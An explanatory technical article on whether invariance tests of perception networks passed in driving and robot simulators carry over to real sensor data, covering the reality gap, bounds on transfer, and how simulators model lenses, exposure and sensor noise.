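# Whether invariance shown in simulation transfers to real sensor data

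## What an invariance test in simulation does

A perception network is a neural network trained to turn sensor data into output that the rest of a vehicle or robot can act on. The output may be boxes around pedestrians and cars (detection), a class label for every pixel or point (segmentation) or, in some designs, a steering angle. The usual inputs are camera images, which are grids of colour values, and lidar point clouds. A lidar fires laser pulses, times the reflections and calculates where each one came from. This produces a set of 3D points, normally each with a brightness value.

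A good perception network gives the same answer when something unimportant changes. For example, a car should brake for a woman on a crossing whether her coat is grey or checked. The coat's appearance is an irrelevant factor. In an invariance test, engineers change one such factor, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the output stays within a stated tolerance. Simulators suit these tests because changing a virtual coat and nothing else takes one line of code. The value of passing in simulation depends on transfer, meaning that the same result also holds on real sensor data from corresponding scenes.

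### From virtual scene to sensor data

A simulator starts with a virtual scene containing the shapes of the road, buildings and people, the materials of their surfaces, the lamps and the sun. It then computes transport, which is how light travels from the lamps and sun via those surfaces to a camera's lens, or how a lidar pulse travels out and back. Finally, a sensor model computes what a given device would record from the signal that arrives, including lens distortion, exposure and noise.

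In *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation*, Mütsch, Gremmelmaier and colleagues (2023) rank driving simulators partly by how finely a user can control them. CARLA, a widely used simulator built on a video-game engine, scores high because every object in it is explicitly described by parameters the user can adjust. Newer simulators that learn a scene from recordings tend to look more realistic but give less control. Control matters more than realism for an invariance test, because the test must change one factor while holding the rest of the scene fixed.

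The transport and sensor stages vary a great deal in quality. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025) describes some lidar simulators that trace each beam through the scene and compute the returned energy from the scattering properties and reflectance of the surface it hits. CARLA's basic lidar is much simpler. According to *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025), it registers a return whenever a ray hits geometry, whereas a real sensor sometimes gets nothing back. For cameras, *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) compared several simplified models using a detector trained on real images. Replacing the lens with an ideal pinhole caused the largest change, probably because it altered the shapes of objects in the image.

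In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe reality as having an observation model that maps the state of the world to sensor readings, which a simulator approximates. Here, R_real denotes the real observation model and R_sim the approximation. Passing an invariance test in simulation shows invariance only under R_sim.

### The test written out

Let s be the scene content that ought to determine the answer, n the irrelevant factor, R the sensor process and f the perception network. Let d be a measure of distance between two outputs, and τ (tau) the tolerance. The network passes for the change from n to n′ if

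d( f(R(s, n)), f(R(s, n′)) ) ≤ τ.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) recommends specifying a perception function this way, by listing its invariants, the ways its input can change without affecting its output. Its examples are snow, lighting level, season and clutter. It also defines equivariants, where a particular change in the input should change the output in a particular way. If a pedestrian moves two metres to the left, the label "pedestrian" should stay the same, but the box should move. So whether a property belongs in s or in n depends on which output the tester is checking.

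Irrelevant factors can also go beyond surface appearance. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of paired driving scenarios in CARLA, includes one in which an advertisement or bus stop shows a picture of a walking child or a red light. The car should drive past exactly as it does when the picture is absent.

The test allows a tolerance, τ, because a slightly different steering angle may still be safe. *DeepRoad* (2018) altered the weather in real road images and compared a network's steering predictions before and after. It first assumed that the angle should not change, but dropped that assumption as too strong. It then counted only the images where the prediction changed by more than an error bound, which corresponds to τ. Choosing τ is therefore a safety judgement, and almost any network can pass if τ is large enough.

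A network can satisfy the inequality and still be wrong. If it misses the pedestrian in both images, its output hasn't changed, so d is zero and it passes. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) address this in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* by stating two separate requirements. Prediction-preservation requires the output to stay the same after the image is changed, which can be checked without knowing the right answer. Correctness-preservation requires performance on the changed images to be no worse than on the originals, so checking it depends on knowing the right answers.

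Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, address this problem differently. They keep only the objects that a network classifies correctly in an easy reference view, then measure the share it still classifies correctly after the change. This filter matters because one of their networks labelled 82.1% of a standard set of photographs correctly but only 24.7% of their rendered images, which included difficult poses and occlusions. The filter removes objects that the network could not recognise in the rendering even before the change, but it does not show that the network would be equally stable on photographs of the remaining objects.

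### A pedestrian, four outfits and three light levels

For example, a simulator might render a car approaching a crossing at night at 40 km/h on low beams, with a pedestrian in its lane 25 m ahead. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) use a standard formula for stopping distance, which is speed times reaction time divided by 3.6, plus speed squared divided by 250 times the friction coefficient. With a one-second reaction time and dry asphalt (friction 0.75), the stopping distance is 11.1 + 8.5 = 19.6 m. By this formula, the car can still stop in time if it detects the pedestrian at 25 m.

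The tester renders this moment twelve times, with four outfits (black, white, a reflective jacket, and black with reflective strips on the limbs) each shown under street lighting of 0, 10 and 20 lux. Everything else stays fixed: the road, the pedestrian's body, pose and position, the headlights, the camera's mounting and settings, and the random seed that generates the sensor noise. If the camera uses automatic exposure, the rule for setting the exposure stays fixed but the exposure itself may change, because a white coat may cause a real camera to darken the whole picture.

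The next step is to compare the outputs. Suppose f outputs boxes labelled "pedestrian". A reasonable d is one minus the overlap of the two boxes (their shared area divided by the area they cover together), with d = 1 if only one image yields a box. Set τ at 0.2. At 20 lux, the network outputs a correct box for the black outfit and a box that overlaps it by 0.93 for the white one, so d = 0.07 and the network passes. With the reflective strips, the network outputs no pedestrian, so d = 1, which is a violation. The simulator supplies the position and class of every object, so nobody has to label the images to know which answer was wrong. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024) also relies on this convenience for robot arms.

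Each comparison changes only the outfit or only the lighting, so that a violation can be traced to one of them. The twelve images yield nine comparisons of other outfits with black clothing and eight of other light levels with 20 lux.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the outfits and light levels are not. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, ran the same grid on a test track with a mannequin and three production cars. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, which published the averages in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). At 20 lux on low beams, automatic braking cut the cars' speed by these amounts:

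| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| White | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The Subaru came close to invariance, while the other two cars violated it. Clothing and light level also interacted. The Mazda braked harder for the reflective jacket than for black clothing at 0 and 10 lux, but less hard at 20 lux, so comparing outfits at only one light level could have led to the opposite conclusion from comparing them at another.

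These results are for whole braking systems, two of which also used radar, so they do not isolate the perception network. Each condition had at most three trials in each of two crossing directions. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke up the human outline, but they could not look inside the systems to check.

### When the factor destroys information

Changing a pedestrian's clothing usually leaves the information needed to detect them in the image, but dense fog removes some of it. Past a certain density, the pixels no longer show the pedestrian, and no network can recover one. Requiring exact invariance to dense fog is therefore wrong, and even dangerous, because a network that stayed fully confident about a pedestrian hidden by the fog would be guessing.

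For degrading factors the sensible requirement is a bounded loss. Let m be a performance measure such as the share of pedestrians detected, n the clear condition, and λ (lambda) the largest acceptable loss. Then

m(n′) ≥ m(n) − λ for every n′ within the operational design domain,

the domain being the set of conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Beyond its edge the right behaviour is to slow down, stop or hand over, and a different test has to check that.

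A tester has to classify each factor together with its range, because the same factor can be irrelevant over one range and relevant over another. Lowering the street lighting from 20 lux to 10 probably leaves a pedestrian plainly visible, but lowering it to 0 may not if the pedestrian is wearing black and the car is using low beams. Even the color of the pedestrian's coat is irrelevant only while there is enough light to distinguish the coat from the road.

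Hu and colleagues use human performance to set the range of image changes over which a network must hold steady. About 2,000 participants tried to recognise cars in images altered in eight ways, including brightness, blur and artificial frost, and the range covered the changes that left their performance intact. For frost, the limit was 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for consistency, on a scale where 0 means no visible degradation. This is a good default for cameras, though the experiment covered image classification and filters applied to finished pictures. The method doesn't work for lidar, because people have no comparable sense to use as the baseline.

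Vassilev and colleagues, at the US standards institute NIST, set an absolute criterion. A simulated car in CARLA approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, and the average confidence of five detectors must reach 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance of 25.55 m, and stay at or above that level. They varied cloud, rain, fog, the position of the sun and objects blocking the sign. Fog and low sun hurt detection most. Because the criterion is tied to stopping distance, λ is no longer arbitrary. But they used the dry-road distance even in rain, and their own formula gives about 51 m for a wet road at that speed, so the criterion is too lenient for the wet scenes.

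### Why the tests run in simulation

An invariance test on real sensor data needs the same scene recorded twice with one thing changed, which ordinary driving almost never provides. Mütsch and colleagues point out that replaying recorded drives does not help, because a recording cannot be changed and each new variant requires new data.

A test track can approximate a simulation's control over conditions, but doing so takes work. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American Automobile Association tested one pedestrian crossing by day and by night, with the mannequin first in standard clothing and then in high-visibility workwear. A robotic platform moved the mannequin. A run was valid only if the car stayed within 1.6 km/h of its target speed and 0.3 m of its line, and the mannequin stayed within 0.1 m of its path. Staff repeated invalid runs until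 they had at least five valid ones per condition.

Even so, the results varied from run to run. In five night runs with standard clothing, the Chevrolet Malibu stopped short of the mannequin once and hit it at 11, 35, 21 and 39 km/h in the others. The Honda Accord braked in three of five night runs with standard clothing and in none of five with high-visibility clothing. If clothing made no difference, three braking runs out of ten would still all fall in the standard-clothing group one time in twelve. The IIHS results for another Honda make the clothing explanation more believable, but five runs with each type of clothing are too few to establish it on their own.

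A simulator removes most of this scatter and makes tests easy to repeat. Vassilev and colleagues ran 972 combinations of weather and occlusion in their first set of experiments, and Ruiz and colleagues rendered 272,000 images of 92 objects. However, some simulators produce different outcomes from identical runs, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026). A tester who doesn't check for this may mistake the variation for an effect of the coat.

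### False confidence and false alarm

That control applies only to R_sim. The reality gap is the difference between what a simulation yields and what the corresponding real situation does. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two errors it can cause in a test result: false confidence, where the system passes in simulation but would fail in reality, and false alarms, where it fails in simulation but would not in reality.

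At the crossing, the simulated test could easily produce a false pass or a false failure. If the simulator renders the pedestrian's reflective strips as ordinary light-grey cloth, the network may pass by finding the pedestrian in every image, then miss the pedestrian on the road, where the strips reflect the headlights straight back at the camera. If the simulator gives a checked coat a shimmering pattern that a real lens would blur away, the network may fail, and engineers could spend a month fixing a weakness that exists only in the simulator. False passes matter far more to a safety argument because they can end with a car hitting someone, while false failures waste effort.

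An invariance result can transfer from simulation to real data even when the two environments differ. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish differences between the environments from differences in how a given system performs in them, and the performance difference can be small even when the environments differ greatly. The factor under test determines which aspects of the simulation must match reality, and how closely.

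Detecting false alarms and detecting false confidence require different samples. *3DB* (2021), a tool for finding weaknesses of vision models in rendered scenes, included a physical check that covered both. For each object, the researchers picked five rendered scenes that the model got right and five that it got wrong, and rebuilt all ten with real objects. Rebuilding only the failures, which are what a tester wants to fix, would have exposed false alarms but missed every case of false confidence.

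## What must hold for a simulated pass to carry over

The claim that results transfer from simulation to reality can mean three things. Suppose an engineer tests networks A and B in clear air and in fog, first in a simulator and then on a road.

- Absolute performance transfers if A detects about the same share of pedestrians in simulation as on the road.
- Ranking transfers if the network that does better in simulation also does better on the road, whatever the scores.
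- Change transfers if fog costs A about as much in simulation as on the road.

An invariance test measures how much a result changes between conditions, such as clear air and fog. A simulated pass carries over only if the change is the same on real data. If simulated and real results match in both conditions, the change must match too, but a match in clear air alone is not enough.

Ranking is the right thing to check when choosing between networks. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) measures the correlation between performance in simulation and in reality, which is similar. But even when that correlation is perfect, simulation can be badly wrong about how much a network's score changes. Suppose three networks all score 0.80 in clear air, both in simulation and on the road. In simulated fog they score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and in real fog 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30. The correlation in fog is exactly 1,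 but the worst network loses 0.02 in simulation and 0.50 on the road.

Tests on robot arms provide some evidence that a simulator can rank networks correctly while misjudging how much a disturbance harms them, or the reverse. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five networks on tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real arm, while disturbing the visuals, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the choice of objects. For each network, it scored the harm from each kind of disturbance from 0 (least harmful) to 1 (most harmful). Visual disturbances averaged 0.008 on the real arm but 0.54 in the SIMPLER simulator, although SIMPLER ranked the networks fairly well under those disturbances (a rank correlation of 0.70). The VLA-Arena simulator came much closer on harm, at 0.095, but its ranking had no correlation with the real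 one.

With only five networks, a rank correlation of 0.70 or more occurs by chance about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence about either simulator. The harm score is also relative, so a simulator in which every disturbance did twice the real damage would match reality perfectly on this score.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced SIMPLER, compared changes in success more directly, by measuring success with and without each disturbance. Unfamiliar plain table colours lowered the success of two versions of one network by 4% on average in reality and 2% in simulation. Unfamiliar patterned tables lowered it by 25% in reality and 24% in simulation. The drop measured in simulation can therefore be close to the real one, but SIMPLER did poorly on other visual disturbances, which suggests checking each factor separately.

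The same researchers also found a case where absolute performance was misleading but the change in performance was informative. A network called Octo-Base never picked up a can in simulation until they corrected the simulated arm's colours. It then succeeded 29.3% of the time with one version of the arm. The 0% was a poor guide to how well Octo-Base normally picks up cans, but the improvement suggested that the network was sensitive to the arm's appearance. When the researchers wrapped a real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance fell more than a rival network's.

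### When the gap cancels

Take an output that is a single number, such as a network's confidence that it has found a pedestrian. Keep the scene fixed, and let y_real(n) and y_sim(n) be the outputs on real and simulated data when the irrelevant factor has the value n. Define the gap as

g(n) = y_real(n) − y_sim(n).

When the factor changes from n to n′, the real output changes by

Δ_real = y_real(n′) − y_real(n)

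= [y_sim(n′) + g(n′)] − [y_sim(n) + g(n)]

= Δ_sim + [g(n′) − g(n)].

This requires no assumptions about the simulator or the network. It implies that a constant gap between simulated and real confidence cancels. If rendered images always make the network 0.10 less confident than real ones, the simulated confidences are all 0.10 too low, but the changes between them are still correct. If the gap grows with the tested factor, the error in the simulated change equals the amount the gap has grown.

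For example, suppose a network's confidence in a pedestrian takes these values:

| | Clear | Fog | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| Simulated | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| Gap (real minus simulated) | 0.10 | −0.23 | −0.33 |

If the largest acceptable loss is 0.10, the network passes in simulation and fails on the road. An engineer who compared only the clear images would not discover this, and might call the simulator conservative because the network was less confident on the simulated images than on the real ones.

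Statisticians call this kind of gap a discrepancy. Barbillon, Forte and Paulo (2021), in *Screening the Discrepancy Function of a Computer Model*, use a standard framework in which a real measurement equals the simulator's output plus the discrepancy plus noise. The discrepancy is a function of the inputs, and they estimate which inputs it depends on, calling those "active" and the rest "inert". A simulated pass on fog invariance therefore carries over only if fog is inert, or nearly so. According to *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017), the discrepancy is usually nonzero and may be highly nonlinear, because simulators rest on simplifications. If it is highly nonlinear, finding the same discrepancy in clear air and in dense fog would not rule out a different one in light fog.

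The identity also holds for averages over many scenes, such as the share of pedestrians detected. However, the gap difference can average zero even when the simulated fog is far too easy in some scenes and far too hard in others.

### What a match in clear weather is worth

*Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (2016) introduced Virtual KITTI, a set of game-engine copies of five real drives. The accuracy of two car trackers differed by less than half a percentage point on average between the drives and the copies, though the researchers had tuned the trackers partly to keep that difference small. They inferred that similar causes would probably have similar effects in the real and virtual worlds, then measured the effects of weather and lighting in the copies.

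By the identity, that inference does not follow. A small gap in ordinary conditions means that g(n) is near zero, and leaves g(n′) completely open. Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020), in *Virtual KITTI 2*, inadvertently supplied a good illustration when they rendered the same five drives again with newer graphics. The old rendering gave a tracking accuracy of 90.1%, against 90.1% on the real drives. The new one gave 91.2% against 91.5%, with the tracker tuned separately for each comparison. Yet the two renderings disagreed about how much each change in conditions mattered:

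| Change in tracking accuracy (percentage points) | Old rendering | New rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Morning light | −6.4 | −0.9 |
| Overcast | −4.5 | −0.3 |
| Rain | −29.8 | −16.5 |
| Fog | −72.8 | −79.6 |

If both versions of rain represent the same real rain, the effect measured with at least one of them is wrong by more than 6 points. Cabon and colleagues caution that the two versions implement the conditions very differently, so they may show different amounts of rain. That would explain the disagreement, but a tester would not know which real rain either number describes.

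### Outputs that cannot be subtracted

Subtracting one bounding box from another does not give a meaningful change, which is why the invariance test uses a distance d between outputs. For a distance, the corresponding result is a bound. It requires d to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two outputs is never longer than a route through a third. Going from the real output at n to the real output at n′ by way of the two simulated outputs gives

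d(real n, real n′) ≤ d(real n, sim n) + d(sim n, sim n′) + d(sim n′, real n′).

So the real change is at most the simulated change plus the gap at n and the gap at n′.

One minus the overlap of two boxes, measured as intersection over union (1−IoU), is also called the Jaccard distance and satisfies the triangle inequality. *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (2016) gives two short proofs. Squared error violates the inequality because the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

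The bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose the simulated change is 0.05, the gap is 0.10 in the original condition and 0.20 in the altered condition, and the tolerance is 0.10. The network passes in simulation, but the upper bound on the real change is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.35. Rearranging the same inequality gives a lower bound of 0.20 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the real change could be above or below the tolerance.

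To guarantee a pass on real data here, the two gaps would have to add up to 0.05 or less. Shifting a 40-pixel-wide pedestrian box sideways by one pixel produces a distance of 0.049, so even a one-pixel disagreement between the real and simulated boxes in one of the two conditions would account for almost all of that 0.05.

The bound can be loose because it adds distances, which ignore direction. If the simulator shifts every box two pixels to the left in both conditions, the shift has no effect on the change, but the bound counts it twice. The bound can also be exact. In the fog example, the gap switched sign, so the bound of 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.23 = 0.35 equals the real loss. A tester can often improve on the bound by breaking the output into numbers, such as the confidence and the position of each edge of the box, and applying the identity to each.

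Control engineers reason similarly when they replace one model of a system with another. *Towards composition of conformant systems* (2015) describes how to derive the properties of a complex model from those of a simpler one and a measure of the distance between them. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) uses a probabilistic limit on that distance, which seems better suited to perception, where some scene will nearly always produce a large gap. If the gap exceeds 0.02 in at most 5% of scenes in clear air and at most 5% of the same scenes in fog, the bound with 0.02 for each gap holds in at least 90% of scenes, because the two sets of exceptions may not overlap.

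### Measuring the gap in both conditions

Whether the output is a number or a bounding box, a tester has to measure the gap between simulation and reality in the altered condition as well as in the clear one. This may seem to defeat the purpose of simulating, because an engineer who has real recordings of a scene in clear air and in fog can compare them directly and doesn't need a simulator for that scene.

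The simulator is useful for the thousands of other scenes, provided that the gap measured on a sample also applies to them. The identity also makes the sample easier to collect. Each real recording needs a simulated version in the same condition, but not a second real recording with only the fog changed. The average gap in fog can come from one set of drives and the average gap in clear air from another, as long as the two sets are otherwise alike. If all the foggy recordings come from motorways and all the clear ones from towns, the difference between the gaps may be due to the roads.

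The gap also depends on both the network and the simulator. Retraining the network can change how it responds to rendered images, so a gap measured before retraining may no longer apply. Showing that the simulator's images have become more realistic is not enough either. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that reducing a discrepancy does not by itself establish that simulated and physical tests have the same outcome.

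### Three ways transfer fails

Simulators sometimes omit the physical effect through which a factor causes errors. For example, lidar has an error called range-walk, in which the measured distance depends on how much light comes back. To account for range-walk, *VisionSIM* (2026) estimates the properties of a commercial lidar from real measurements. In an idealised lidar without this effect, repainting a car doesn't move any of the simulated points. A network that uses only the points' positions then passes the test because its input hasn't changed. A tester can catch this extreme case by comparing the two simulated inputs before looking at the outputs.

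Some simplifications prevent a simulation from revealing a class of failure. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) tested driving software efficiently by replacing a lidar detector with a fast approximation that, by design, never reports an object that is not there. This set-up therefore cannot show whether some factor would make the real detector report phantom obstacles.

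When a simulator omits an effect present in real sensor data, a network usually appears more invariant in simulation than it is. It appears less invariant when the missing effect would have helped it. For example, a network may fail on a dark street in a simulator that lacks automatic exposure, even though a real camera would have brightened the image enough for it to pass.

Transfer also fails when the simulator changes other things along with the factor being tested. Virtual KITTI's fog and rain came with altered lighting, so a drop in accuracy may be partly due to the light. Changing both is reasonable in a test of rainy weather, because real rain usually comes with a darker sky, but wrong in a test of raindrops alone. An unwanted extra change will usually produce a false alarm, because the network is subjected to two disturbances at once. But it can produce false confidence if it makes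 the task easier. For instance, the only white coat in a simulator's library might come on a taller pedestrian, who is easier to detect.

Finally, the network may rely on different evidence in rendered images than in real ones. Suppose rendered pedestrians have unnaturally crisp outlines and the network detects them by those outlines. Changing a pedestrian's coat then won't affect detection in simulation. But a real camera blurs the outline, so the network may have to rely on clothing and miss someone in an unusual coat, despite passing the simulated test. The network could also fail in simulation but pass on real data, if it relies on a quirk of the rendering that the new coat happens to cover.

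Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, used decisive-feature fidelity to compare the parts of a real and a synthetic image that decide the output. Of 2,880 cases, they flagged 426 in which the image and the output seemed to match well but the deciding evidence differed markedly. Their rule ranks cases against each other, so the count shows that such mismatches occur but not how common they are. These mismatches make the gap between simulation and reality hard to measure, because real and simulated outputs may agree in every sampled scene and then diverge in the next one.

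One experiment on a small wheeled robot suggests that a simulated pass can be much less reliable than a simulated failure. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) applied 60 alterations to the robot's camera images, running each twice in simulation and comparing both runs with the physical robot. When the simulated robot left its track, the real one did too in 58 of 61 comparisons. When the simulated robot stayed on, the real one still left the track in 28 of 59. The researchers suspect that effects missing from the simulator, such as sensor noise, friction and lighting, caused the mismatch. But the real track also had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may explain some of those 28 failures.

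## Simulated cameras: lighting, texture and sensor noise

In the wheeled-robot experiment, the researchers suspected that sensor noise and lighting were among the effects missing from their simulator. Noise enters the image after the virtual scene has been lit, in the sensor, where light frees electrons and a processor turns the electron counts into a picture. According to *VisionSIM*, general-purpose simulators such as CARLA mostly idealise the sensor, so what happens there gets much less attention than the scene.

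### Surfaces and light

The material of a virtual surface usually consists of a texture (an image wrapped around the object) and numbers for properties such as roughness and shininess. The renderer uses these to calculate how much light the surface sends towards the camera.

Some materials don't fit this scheme. Road signs and the strips on high-visibility clothing are retroreflective, which means they send light back towards its source. *VisionSIM* does not directly support such surfaces, and imitates a retroreflective stop sign with a manually raised reflectance. But the imitation still scatters light in all directions, so it won't look bright in a car's own headlights and dull under a street lamp, as a real sign does.

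The two main ways to compute how light travels are rasterization and ray tracing. Rasterization projects each object's triangles onto the image and colours the pixels they cover. It is fast, but shadows, reflections and light bouncing between surfaces all need separate approximations. Ray tracing follows paths of light through the scene and produces those effects directly, but it takes more computation. With too few rays per pixel, it also leaves a grain that looks like sensor noise but is unrelated to the sensor.

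CARLA's game engine, Unreal, mainly rasterizes, though newer versions trace some rays for reflected light. Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robotics simulator, uses a ray-tracing renderer. Isaac Lab is a robot-learning toolkit that can run on Isaac Sim. According to its documentation page *Camera*, it also offers a rasterizer, which users can switch to without changing the rest of the camera's configuration.

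*Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a dataset of 105,500 synthetic traffic-sign images, provides a rasterized and a ray-traced version of every image. Running an invariance test on both versions is an easy check. If the network passes on one and fails on the other, the result depends on how the simulator handles light. Matching results are less informative, because both renderers use the same materials.

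### The lens and the exposure

An ideal pinhole camera gives a sharp, undistorted picture. A real lens bends straight lines near the edges, darkens the corners (vignetting), blurs fine detail and scatters bright light across the image (flare).

Isaac Sim can reproduce the distortion of a calibrated lens, but NVIDIA's *Camera Sensors* warns that one option for custom distortion doesn't work in version 6.0 and that the renderer uses a pinhole model instead. A user who chooses that option without seeing the warning will therefore simulate a pinhole camera, the substitution that caused the largest change in *Camera simulation for robot simulation*.

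CARLA adds most lens effects after rendering the image. *Cameras and sensors*, from an older version of its documentation, lists vignetting, a glow around intense lights, lens flare and out-of-focus blur. *Camera post-process presets* describes similar settings in the CARLA version built on Unreal Engine 5. These settings adjust how the picture looks, and users have to match them to a real lens themselves. *Synset Signset Germany* bases its blur on a particular 35 mm lens. In *Methodology, Procedures and Protocols for Evaluation of Applications and Virtual Test Facilities*, Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues use a test bench to check how well simulated copies of three real cameras match the originals, comparing their images of calibration charts.

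Exposure time determines both the motion blur and the number of electrons. In CARLA's *SceneCaptureSensor 8cpp source*, the simulator derives an exposure time from its automatic exposure and uses it to set the blur:

t = N² / 2^EV

Here N is the lens's f-number and EV is the exposure value, a logarithmic scale of scene brightness. At f/2, the exposure would last 0.12 milliseconds in bright sun (EV 15) and 31 milliseconds on a brightly lit street at night (EV 7), before any limits that CARLA imposes. A car at 50 km/h travels 43 cm in 31 milliseconds.

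*VisionSIM* creates blur by adding up the frames within one exposure. It needs many of them, because too few leave ghost images instead of a smooth smear. Rendering them all is slow, so in one test it rendered at about 100 frames per second and used a neural network to fill in the rest, up to 6,400 frames per second. This took under four minutes, compared with over four hours for rendering every frame.

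### Noise, counted in electrons

Photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next with a variance of N, which engineers call shot noise. Reading out the pixel adds an error of its own, the read noise, with standard deviation r. The two are independent, so their variances add:

variance = N + r²

Suppose the read noise is 5 electrons.

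- A bright pixel with 10,000 electrons has a variance of 10,025 and a standard deviation of 100, or 1% of the signal.
- A dark pixel with 25 electrons has a variance of 50 and a standard deviation of 7.1, or 28% of the signal.

Read noise is negligible in the bright pixel but makes up half of the variance in the dark one.

*DiffPhysCam* (2025), a camera simulator, uses a noise model of this kind and adds dark current, the electrons that heat frees in the sensor even without light. These build up during the exposure, so the longer exposures used at night make the noise worse. The simulator also replaces the true distribution of photon counts with a Gaussian, which *DiffPhysCam* describes as acceptable if there are enough photons. But at an average of 2 electrons, a real pixel collects no electrons 14% of the time, while the Gaussian gives an impossible negative count 8% of the time.

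A common shortcut is to add Gaussian noise of the same strength to every pixel of the finished image. This goes wrong at night, because pixels that are equally bright in the finished image can come from different numbers of electrons. Suppose white corresponds to 10,000 electrons by day, and at night the camera amplifies the signal so that white corresponds to 100. A pixel at a quarter of the white level holds 2,500 electrons by day and 25 at night. It is the same grey in both pictures, but its noise is 2% of the signal by day and 28% at night.

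With a typical tone curve (output = input^(1/2.2)), the sensor noise in this example is about 1.2 brightness steps out of 255 by day and 17 at night. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* added uniform noise of about 2.5 steps, which in this example would be about twice the right amount by day and a seventh of it at night.

### Why noise must come before tone mapping

Each pixel in an ordinary colour sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter. The image signal processor estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing), removes noise, corrects the colours, reduces the wide range of brightness to 256 levels (tone mapping) and often compresses the file. All these steps alter the noise.

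Tone mapping amplifies differences in shadows more than in highlights. In the daytime picture above, the curve is 26 times steeper at 25 electrons than at white, so the dark pixel's 7 electrons of noise become 2.2 brightness steps, while the white pixel's 100 electrons become only 1.2. The dark pixel was less noisy than the white one before tone mapping and is noisier afterward. Adding the same amount of noise to every pixel after tone mapping cannot reproduce this reversal. It also gets glare wrong, because it speckles pixels saturated by headlights, which should always have the maximum value.

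Demosaicing spreads one pixel's error to its neighbours as a coloured blotch, and noise reduction may remove the weave of a coat along with the noise. If the simulator adds noise last, it tests the network on fine grain rather than on the blotches and smears that appear in real images from the road.

Isaac Sim includes a separate sensor pipeline that adds noise at the correct stage, before image processing. According to NVIDIA, it takes unprocessed brightness values from the renderer, converts them to a colour-filter mosaic and adds Gaussian and shot noise, then compresses the range, demosaics, removes noise and tone-maps. *VisionSIM* also adds noise before processing. However, Isaac Lab's own image-processing stage is off by default and has no noise step even when switched on, and CARLA's older documentation describes only a grain effect that adds a little noise to the render. A safety assessor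 therefore cannot tell from the simulator's name which noise model was applied to the images.

The noise parameters also have to fit the camera. *SNIC* (2025) compared two kinds of synthetic noise with real noisy photographs. For iPhones, noise calibrated to each camera was clearly closer to real noise than noise based on the model in the phone's raw image files. The improvement was modest for Sony cameras.

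### What a lighting or texture test changes

A simulated lighting test usually moves the sun, adds cloud or dims the lamps. If the simulator has automatic exposure but no proper noise model, dimming all the lamps equally may hardly change the image, because the exposure compensates. The network could then pass the test because its input stayed almost the same. A real camera already at its longest exposure can only amplify the signal it captures. Halving the light can then reduce a dark pixel's signal from 25 electrons to 12.5, and its signal-to-noise ratio from 3.5 to 2.0.

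Fixed exposure produces the opposite error, a false alarm on a dark street that a real camera would have brightened. Isaac Lab's processing settings stay constant after the camera is created, and *VisionSIM* lists automatic exposure and white balance as possible future additions.

A texture test typically changes the image on a coat but not its shape, folds or shininess, while a real change of coat alters all of them. The choice of coats is also narrow, because most simulators based on game engines have a limited set of mostly hand-made objects, as Mütsch and colleagues point out. Passing the test with every coat in the simulator's library is therefore weak evidence about coats that aren't in it.

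Simulated cameras can also render fine patterns wrongly. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, one pixel covers 1.5 cm at a distance of 25 m. If a coat has a check finer than that, a real lens and sensor would blend it into an average colour. A renderer that traces one ray per pixel takes the colour of a single point instead, so the coat may break up into speckles or false stripes. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* found little difference between one ray per pixel and four, but its targets were plainly coloured cones.

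Several lighting effects that trouble real cameras are partly or wholly outside what these simulators cover:

- **Low sun.** CARLA can lower the sun and add lens flare. In a real car, dust and scratches on the windscreen also spread a veil of light over the picture and reduce its contrast. Low sun was already one of the two most harmful conditions in the CARLA tests by Vassilev and colleagues, and the real effect may be worse.
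- **Headlight glare.** The renderer has to keep brightness values far above white, and the lens model has to spread them as the real lens would. A generic glow imitates the look without predicting how much of a nearby pedestrian disappears.
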